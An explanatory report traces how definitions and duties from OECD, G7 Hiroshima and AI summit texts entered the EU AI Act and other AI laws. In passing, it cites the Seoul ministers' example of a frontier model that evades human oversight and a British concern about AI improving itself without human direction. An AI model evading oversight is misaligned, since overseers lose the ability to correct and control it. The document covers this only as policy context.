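# How wording from the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits entered AI law

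## The forums, their texts and their legal force

Since 2019 governments have agreed a series of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI) that create no legal duties. The texts that matter most for later law come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Hiroshima AI Process of the Group of Seven (G7), and the AI summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. A *forum text* is a declaration, recommendation, code or set of commitments from such a forum. A *binding instrument*, which does create legal duties, is a statute, an EU regulation or a ratified treaty.

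Since 2024 the EU, South Korea, Japan, California and New York have passed binding laws on AI. Some of their definitions, risk lists and company duties also appear in the forum texts, a few of them word for word. Comparing the documents is enough to show these matches, but it is harder to establish how they arose. The forum may have supplied the words, taken them from a draft law, or drawn on the same older source as the law. *Borrowing* means that wording or a concept passed from one text into a later one, and resemblance alone does not prove it.

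### Who writes the texts

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. The European Union takes part in its work, but China and India are not members. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft recommendation and approved it in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. Non-members can also adhere to the Recommendation, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed a set of principles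 taken from the OECD text.

The OECD Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an *AI system*, which determines what the principles cover. On 3 May 2024 it made broader changes, including new language on misinformation and on people's ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

The G7 is a looser body, with no founding treaty or secretariat. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The presidency rotates each year, and the government holding it steers the drafting. Japan held it in 2023, when the leaders met in Hiroshima and started a process on generative AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group that takes part in that process, keeps a timeline of it. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*,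 the leaders issued the two main texts, a set of 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 actions, on 30 October 2023. Both are addressed to organisations that develop *advanced AI systems*, the G7's term for the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. The OECD Recommendation, by contrast, is addressed primarily to governments.

Japan later brought in more countries through a Friends Group, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026. The G7 also asked the OECD to work out how to monitor the code. After a pilot with 20 organisations, the OECD opened a public reporting framework in February 2025. By May 2026, according to CAIDP, 25 organisations had published reports. The OECD therefore runs the G7's reporting as well as maintaining its own definition.

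The AI summits have no standing membership, and participants attend by invitation. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the first summit was meant to identify next steps for the safe development of *frontier AI*, the summits' term for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, followed by France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026.

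Support varies from one summit text to the next. The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris statement, but the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gave a total of more than 90. Governments see such texts before the meeting. A draft of the New Delhi Declaration reached a working party of the Council of the European Union with the endorsing countries still listed as "A", "B" and "C", and it already referred to "voluntary and non-binding" guidelines.

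Companies, academics and campaigners take part in all three forums, but in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) concludes that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation. The three forums also involve largely the same states. Every G7 country belongs to the OECD, and all seven endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so one government's preferred wording could reach three texts without being copied from one to another.

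The list below gives the main texts in order of adoption. It includes two American documents from 2023 because they are possible sources for both the forums' texts and the laws.

| Date | Text | Who adopted it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI (revisions: 8 November 2023, 3 May 2024) | OECD Council | Not binding |
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven American AI companies | Not binding |
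| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders | Not binding |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 on AI | US president | Binding until its revocation in January 2025, mainly on federal agencies |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Not binding |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | Not binding |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies at first | Not binding |
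| 13 June 2024 | EU AI Act (amendment: 8 July 2026) | European Parliament and Council | Binding |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opening for signature) | Council of Europe | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| 26 December 2024 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Binding since January 2026 |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries and organisations | Not binding |
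| 28 May 2025 | Japan's AI Promotion Act | Diet | Binding |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts; the Commission published it | Voluntary means of showing compliance |
| 29 September 2025 | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | State legislature and governor | Binding |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | State legislature and governor | Binding |
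| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations at first | Not binding |

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses with heavy requirements, such as software that sorts job applications. Some other systems are subject to transparency requirements, but most have no requirements under the Act. A separate chapter covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It sets extra requirements for models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Parliament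 and the Council, which represents the member states, added this chapter to the 2021 proposal during negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Its largest change was to delay the high-risk rules, which should have applied in full by August 2027, because the national authorities and the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

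Most of the rest of the Act already applies. The definitions and the first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act's remaining rules also began to apply. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The parts of the Act that most resemble the forum texts, its definition of an AI system and its chapter on the most capable models, are therefore in force.

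### What binds whom

When a text calls on developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, the consequences of skipping the tests depend on what kind of document it is.

The forums' AI texts are not legally binding, and governments choose this deliberately. The OECD Council, for example, can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding. It chose a Recommendation for AI. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adherents should do their best to carry out. A G7 code or a summit declaration has much the same political weight but less institutional support.

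A *recital* is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. Recitals "do not bind on their own", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an unofficial reference site, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The ninth ban, for example, exempts general-purpose tools whose makers have taken "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital in the EU's amending regulation suggests what those safeguards could include, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. A company that never does this has not broken the recital, but it may have trouble persuading a regulator that its safeguards were adequate. Wording from a forum text can therefore enter an EU law through a recital and influence the outcome of a case without creating a duty.

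The articles of the AI Act have full legal force. The Act's closing words, in *Article 113*, make it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so no national parliament has to pass a law before it applies. Most international agreements bind only states. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that an EU regulation binds private companies as well as governments, and that people can rely on it in ordinary national courts.

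The EU's *Code of Practice* of July 2025 falls between these. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it elaborates are in the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show another way of meeting them. The Commission treats the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for complying with EU law. However, European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance, which matters in a dispute. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one.

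The 2026 amendment also lets a company offer commitments to fix the problem when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, is investigating it over certain AI systems. The Office can make these commitments legally binding by decision, and the company then faces a fine if it breaks them.

An American state statute binds the developers it covers. In California, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. A state statute's reach depends on the state's jurisdiction, and Congress could override it with a federal law. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and signing is an earlier and weaker step. Golpayegani and colleagues report that 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by March 2026 but that none had ratified it, so it had no binding force at that date. Even a treaty in force usually reaches companies only through the domestic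 law of the countries that join it.

### Four kinds of evidence for borrowing

**Identical wording** is the most visible evidence that two texts are related, and it is stronger when the shared passage is long and unusual. The word "trustworthy" appearing in two AI texts is very weak evidence. Natorski finds the same rhetorical habits, such as pairing AI's opportunities with its risks, in documents from the UN, the OECD and the Bletchley summit. But two committees are very unlikely to separately write the same twenty words in the same order, with the same peculiar choice of verb. Even then, identical wording shows only that the texts are related, not which came first or whether both drew on a third.

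**Express citation** is stronger evidence of borrowing, provided the later text cites the earlier one as the source of the particular words at issue. Many citations are only courtesies. The preamble of the OECD Recommendation, for example, refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is clearly not the source of its definition of an AI system. The OECD states on its website that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN use its definition, but an acknowledgement from any of them would be stronger evidence, because the OECD has an interest in its own influence.

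**Testimony of drafters** covers explanatory notes, committee papers and participants' accounts. It can reveal motives that the finished text does not state. For instance, the OECD's background note explains that the 2023 revision replaced "real" with "physical" partly for "alignment with other international processes". This is good evidence that the drafters were considering other texts, though the note does not name those texts. Negotiators' later recollections need more caution, since people tend to remember their own contributions as decisive.

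**Order in time** is the weakest of the four. Dates can rule out a source that did not yet exist in any form, but they cannot show that a later text borrowed from an earlier one. Adoption dates are also a poor guide to when people wrote the words. The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration followed two days later, and the OECD adopted its new definition on 8 November. But the OECD committee had approved its draft definition on 16 October, before the other two texts came out, and officials do not write a summit declaration in two days, so the order of adoption does not show which text drew on which. The AI Act was under negotiation throughout that autumn, so wording could have passed between it and these texts in either direction.

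Two texts can share wording because both derive from an earlier text, a *common ancestor*, and this can look almost exactly like one borrowing from the other. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls for AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and the AI Act, adopted seven months later, aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act did not take the phrase from Bletchley. The OECD Recommendation had already combined the two adjectives in May 2019, and an EU expert group had published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* a month before that. The order of those two is unclear, because the OECD committee had approved its draft in March 2019, but the EU group had published a draft in December 2018.

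Scholars have long used a test to trace how manuscripts descend from one another, and it also works for legal texts. If a passage reached two documents separately from the same source, the wording they share should already be in that source. If both contain an addition or a quirk that the source lacks, it probably passed from one to the other or reached both through an intermediate draft. The test requires the drafts as well as the final versions, and the G7 and the summit hosts publish few of their drafts.

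## Where the forum texts agree and where they differ

The forum texts of 2019 to 2024 agree on most general points, including managing AI according to its risks, considering a system's whole life cycle and protecting human rights. They differ more in which systems they cover, whom they address and how much detail they give on what developers should do.

| | OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Hiroshima principles and code (October 2023) | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Seoul Declaration (May 2024) |
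|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All AI systems | Advanced AI systems | AI in general, with most detail on frontier AI | AI in general, with one passage on frontier AI |
| Risk-based approach | A "systematic risk management approach" to each phase | Actions "commensurate to the risks" | "Risk-based policies" that can differ between countries | Compatible national frameworks "in line with a risk-based approach" |
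| Lifecycle | A full definition, from planning to retirement | Design, development, deployment and use | Safety "across the AI lifecycle" | Design, development, deployment and use |
| Who bears responsibility | Everyone with an active role, according to that role; separate recommendations for governments | Organisations that develop advanced AI systems | All actors, but frontier developers especially | Developers and deployers of frontier AI especially |
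| Testing | Controlled environments for trying out systems, but no particular tests | Internal and independent external tests, before release and at other points | Safety tests and evaluations by developers; testing tools for governments | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes |
| Transparency | Information on capabilities and limits, notice that people are dealing with AI, and a basis for challenging its output | Public reports on each significant new release | "Context-appropriate" openness about plans for handling harmful capabilities | No specific provision |
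| Security | Systems that are "robust, secure and safe" | Physical, cyber and insider-threat safeguards | Cybersecurity as an area of risk | Only the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Human rights | AI actors should respect them, including labour rights | Organisations should respect them; states must meet their existing obligations | Their protection "needs to be addressed" | A call to protect and promote them |

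Whether a text mentions democracy seems to depend partly on which countries took part. The texts from the OECD, the G7 and the Seoul leaders all mention democratic values, and China took part in none of them. The Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed, mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms but not democracy. China's participation can't be the whole explanation, because the Seoul ministers' statement also leaves out democracy, and China did not join it, although Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did.

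### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code

The OECD Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, covering inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations tell governments to invest in research, support data and computing infrastructure, adapt their policies, prepare workers and co-operate internationally. Most of the principles describe a result without specifying how to achieve it. For example, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, but the Recommendation has no test for what is unreasonable.

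In the 2024 revision, the OECD added passages on misuse, responsible business conduct and environmental sustainability. It also expanded its wording on traceability and risk management. The revised principles still apply to every AI system, with no separate tier for the most capable models.

The G7 texts are about that tier. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* sets out eleven principles, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats them as eleven actions with more detail under each. Developers should:

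1. test for risks and reduce them, before and after release;
2. watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish reports on what their systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses;
4. share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. secure their systems, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training;
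7. help users identify AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks;
8. prioritise research on reducing risks;
9. prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 is the longest and lists dangers to test for, from weapons to disinformation. The wording gets softer towards the end. Developers "should" test, report and secure their models, but the G7 only encourages them to act on standards, data quality and copyright. The code is also weaker than the principles on the contested issue of training data. The principles support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", whereas the code lists transparency as one of several measures that developers "could" take. However, only the code mentions copyright.

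The G7 describes its code as a "living document to build on the existing OECD AI Principles". Under the OECD's safety principle, systems should be secure and safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" so that they "do not pose unreasonable" risks, and action 1 of the code contains both phrases in the same order. The code's next sentence is about traceability and repeats the OECD's list, "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions", but the OECD expects AI actors to "ensure" traceability, while the G7 only expects developers to "seek to enable" it. Action 9 includes "responsible stewardship of trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the heading of the OECD's principles. All of this wording was already in the 2019 Recommendation, and the G7 cites the OECD expressly, so this is a clear case of borrowing between forums.

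In the code, however, the G7 only promises to develop proposals for monitoring "in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and other stakeholders" (GPAI is the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental initiative). The G7 gave the OECD the job of monitoring later. The OECD was already part of the process by then. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists an OECD report as one of the four elements of the wider G7 framework. The other three are the code, joint projects and the guiding principles, which by then came in two versions. The second version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, extends the eleven principles to everyone involved with advanced AI, where relevant, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.

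### Bletchley, Seoul and the citations between forums

The Bletchley Declaration contains less about what companies should do, but it describes the danger in stronger terms. The countries agreed that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase with no equivalent in the OECD or G7 texts. They said they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies and support an international research network on frontier AI safety. None of them promised to pass a law or make tests compulsory.

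The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), adopted by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. It supports national AI safety institutes and takes note of a set of safety commitments by companies. The next day, ministers issued a more detailed document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their two examples of such risks were a model that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

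The forums cited each other more often in later texts. The operative text of the OECD Recommendation refers to work in "other" forums without naming them. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued with the Hiroshima code, the leaders promised to work with the OECD and GPAI and looked forward to the British summit two days later. The Bletchley Declaration names neither the OECD nor the G7, but it mentions "common principles and codes of conduct", probably an allusion to the Hiroshima texts. The Seoul Declaration names the Bletchley summit, the Hiroshima code, the company commitments and the OECD principles, which the OECD had updated 18 days earlier.

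These citations rarely identify the source of a particular phrase. The Seoul leaders, who wrote that they were building on the Bletchley Declaration, probably adapted one phrase from it. The declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" on frontier developers, and the Seoul leaders extended the idea to deployers by recognising the "particular responsibility" of organisations "developing and deploying" frontier AI. The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" is harder to trace, and an American source is at least as likely as a forum one. It is in the Hiroshima and Seoul texts, but also in the title of Executive Order 14110, which the US president signed on the day the G7 published its code, and in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that the Seoul leaders welcomed.

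### Three names for the most capable models

The G7 defines *advanced AI systems* as the most advanced ones, and gives foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative systems as examples. The definition is nearly circular and includes no measure of "most advanced", so companies must judge for themselves whether the code is meant for them.

The Bletchley Declaration defines *frontier AI* somewhat more fully. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and some narrow (task-specific) AI if its capabilities could cause harm. A specialised model for designing proteins could therefore qualify. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, a large share of the models now on sale are frontier AI, including many cheap ones. If the threshold rises as the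 technology improves, only the latest few models from the leading developers qualify. The Seoul ministers didn't settle this. They wrote of "frontier AI models or systems" throughout, so they also didn't choose between the underlying model and the product built around it.

*General-purpose AI* is a wider category than frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration uses the term as part of its definition of frontier AI. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by their breadth of ability, so a chatbot model well behind the leaders can qualify. A model that only designs proteins probably would not, however dangerous it was. The Act's closest counterpart to frontier AI is the smaller group of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The three terms are not synonyms, and a legislature's choice among them changes which companies the law covers.

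### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement refers often to earlier texts but contains very little about frontier risk. The signatories at the AI Action Summit (2025) acknowledged the work of the OECD and the Hiroshima Process, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the statement, and the only risks it names are those to information integrity. It also omits the thresholds for severe risk that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then. It instead covers access for developing countries, energy use, jobs and market concentration.

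Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused (Business Standard, 2025). The British government objected to what the text lacked, saying it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States objected to the regulatory approach behind the text. Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest American explanation in his speech to the summit, warning that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

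Both countries again endorsed the summit text at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026), though that text has much less in it. The list of endorsers has grown to 92: the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 90 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration names no earlier forum text. It does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "human rights", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. On security, the participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They twice mentioned respect for national sovereignty or national laws. The older vocabulary that remains is mostly adjectives ("secure, trustworthy and robust AI") and a mention of the AI lifecycle.

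### The G7, the G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G7 also turned towards economics in 2025. *G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit, describes the AI measures from the 2025 meeting in Kananaskis, Canada, as aiming at growth, resilience and competitiveness. The leaders remained interested in the subject. The G7 Research Group, which tracks their promises, found that digital matters made up 47% of all commitments in the Kananaskis declarations.

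That share fell at the next summit, in Evian, France, in June 2026, but the most capable models were back on the agenda. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders responded to the rapid advance of "frontier artificial intelligence models", a term from the AI summits rather than the G7. They tasked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. In October, an online meeting of G7 digital ministers led to a chair's statement on frontier AI safety, with a high-level expert group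 as one option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026). A chair's statement goes out in the name of the presidency, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a joint text.

The G20 was moving the other way under its American presidency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes on which ministers agreed in September. They include "pro-innovation policy frameworks", intellectual property and supply chains, but not safety. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that before the leaders' meeting in Miami in December, Washington would also press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

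Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
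- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Few of the proposal's policies are new. The OECD's 2024 revision already calls for ways to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. The Hiroshima code already includes openness about risks, incident reports, independent tests and a preference for socially useful AI. The reason for urgency has changed. Burnham is concerned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and the proposal's core principle is that humans must always keep control.

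The Compact could also reach domestic law more directly than its predecessors. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the government keeps to that order, British drafters will have a forum text available when they start. But the Compact is still one government's proposal, and American support looks doubtful given the US position in the G20.

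### Whether agreement peaked in 2023 and 2024

Agreement has grown, judged by the number of signatures. The Bletchley Declaration initially had the support of 28 countries, the Paris statement 58, and the New Delhi Declaration 90, including the United States, which had not signed the Paris statement.

The most substantive joint text from the summits so far is the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024, which described particular severe risks and planned to set thresholds for them. Neither summit since has produced a joint declaration that comes close. The group behind the Seoul statement was smaller, however, since China had endorsed the general warning at Bletchley but joined neither text in Seoul. Across the four summits, fewer governments have fairly consistently accepted the more specific texts. The G7's renewed attention to frontier models in 2026 and the British proposal show that governments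 are taking up the subject again, but not yet that a wide group of states agrees on it.

A more hopeful explanation for the thin later texts is that the work had moved to legislation. South Korea, Japan, California and New York all adopted AI laws between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in the same period. A government with a statute has less need of a declaration. But this doesn't explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris, and most of the 90 countries in New Delhi have no such law. Any wording on severe risks that legislators borrowed from the forums had to come from the 2023 and 2024 texts, because the Paris statement had none.

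## The definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines which software an AI law applies to. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) points out that a law needs a precise definition of AI, but computer science researchers have no widely accepted one.

Most legislators have therefore reused an existing text. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for American policymakers, traces almost every legal definition of AI to one of four sources: the OECD Recommendation of 2019, an American defence act of 2018, a US bill on automated decisions, and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI.

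The table compares ten versions in the OECD family. The Council of the European Union is a different body from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the AI convention.

| Version | Objectives | Does the system "infer"? | Outputs listed | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | Effect on environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Human-defined | No mention | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels | No mention | "influencing" |
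| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Human-defined | Only in the phrase "model inference" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | No mention | No mention | "influencing" |
| European Commission proposal, April 2021 | Human-defined | No mention | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | No mention | No mention | "influencing" |
| Council of the EU, December 2022 | A given set | Yes | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | "Elements of autonomy" | No mention | "influencing" |
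| European Parliament, June 2023 | Explicit or implicit | No mention | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels | No mention | "influence" |
| OECD, November 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Varies between systems | Varies between systems | "can influence" |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels | Possible but not necessary | "can influence" |
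| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Varies between systems | Varies between systems | "may influence" |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Content, decisions, predictions, recommendations | No mention | No mention | "can influence" |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Explicit or implicit | It "can" infer | No list | Varies | No mention | "can influence" |

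### The 2019 text and its American copy

Under the OECD's 2019 text, an AI system is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The text adds that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The OECD defined AI by what a system does and left out how it works. This avoided a list of techniques that would soon be out of date, but the definition also covered some very simple devices. A digital thermostat, for example, decides when to switch on the heating to reach a temperature that a person has chosen, and it warms a real room.

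In August 2018, the US Congress gave five alternative descriptions of AI in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, including a system that learns from experience and one "designed to think or act like a human". Congress later used the OECD's definition for the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The first sentence of that Act's definition, now section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024), is almost word for word the OECD's.

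Congress replaced the OECD's sentence on autonomy with one about how AI systems work. In that sentence, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to work out options for information or action. The sentence also comes from the OECD, though not from its Recommendation. A longer description by the OECD's expert group in 2019 has the same three steps in nearly the same words, which are too unusual for the match to be a coincidence. Adams and colleagues also trace the 2020 Act to the OECD.

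The OECD's experts had allowed for people to build the models manually. Congress dropped that option, so a program that only applies rules written by staff is less clearly AI under the American statute than under the OECD text.

The statute still has its original wording. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy uses the definition in section 9401(3), as the notes to the U.S. Code show, and so does a Senate bill in the current Congress.

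### How the EU drafts changed the wording

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 combined OECD wording with a list of techniques. An AI system was software that could generate outputs for "human-defined objectives", the OECD's phrase, and that its developers had built with at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
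- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

A company could check its software against this list fairly easily, and the Commission would have had the power to update the list without a new law. But the third group covered much of ordinary statistics, so a shop that forecast its sales with a textbook formula would have counted as using an AI system. The Commission also added "content" to the OECD's list of outputs, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

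The member states wanted a narrower definition. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed a compromise in which an AI system "infers how to achieve" its objectives. The Council kept the word "infers" in its negotiating position of December 2022. It deleted the annex, including the statistical approaches listed there, and required an AI system to use machine learning or a logic- or knowledge-based approach. The Council said it wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software.

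Parliament removed techniques from the definition entirely. In March 2023 its political groups agreed to use OECD wording, and in June Parliament adopted the resulting definition as part of its negotiating position. The new text replaced "software" with the OECD's "machine-based system" and added the OECD phrase "varying levels of autonomy". According to the preamble of that position, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" to provide legal certainty and wide acceptance.

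Parliament's definition used two phrases that were not in the OECD definition of the time, "explicit or implicit" objectives and "physical or virtual" environments. The OECD adopted both in November 2023.

### The OECD's revision of November 2023

The OECD published an explanation of each change. It replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones because developers do not always write a system's objectives down. One of its examples is a self-driving car, which follows programmed traffic rules without "knowing" that their purpose is to protect lives. Another is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that nobody had defined such a model's objectives, but the new wording removes that argument.

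The OECD gives "infers" a wide meaning. A system infers when it runs its input through one or more models and algorithms to compute an output, as an image-recognition system does when it turns pixels into a label. The input can include rules as well as data, and it can come from people. The OECD also counts knowledge-based approaches as AI, along with machine learning. On this reading, much conventional software infers, so the word restricts the definition less than it seems to.

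The OECD considers content to be technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the definition already covered generative systems, and adding the word "content" only made this explicit. The reference to adaptiveness also changed little. It describes systems that keep changing after release, such as a recommender that learns a user's tastes, but a system that never changes still qualifies.

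The 2023 revision also moved the word "can". The 2019 definition covered a system that *can* make predictions or decisions "influencing" an environment, while the newer one covers a system that infers how to generate outputs that *can* influence an environment. A fraud detector whose warnings nobody reads fits the newer wording better, because its outputs need only be able to influence an environment.

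The OECD was due to report on the whole Recommendation by 2024, but it revised the definition first, as a matter of urgency. It gave two reasons: the rise of generative AI, and a chance to align its definition with rule-making elsewhere, "including in the European Union and Japan". Alignment, it added, would reinforce its own "foundational position" in international AI governance. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the new text would probably go into the AI Act. EU law-making therefore influenced the timing of the OECD's revision. (The hoped-for alignment with Japan did not follow in statute, where Japan's 2025 law defines AI technology in quite different words.)

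EU drafts probably also influenced the wording. Four of the OECD's changes appeared in them first: "content" in the Commission's proposal, "infers how to" in the Council's compromise, and "explicit or implicit" and "physical" in Parliament's position. Three of the four are weaker evidence. "Content" was also in a 2022 definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and by 2023 anyone revising a definition of AI had reason to mention it. Parliament's two phrases could have come from OECD working drafts, since the EU takes part in the OECD's work.

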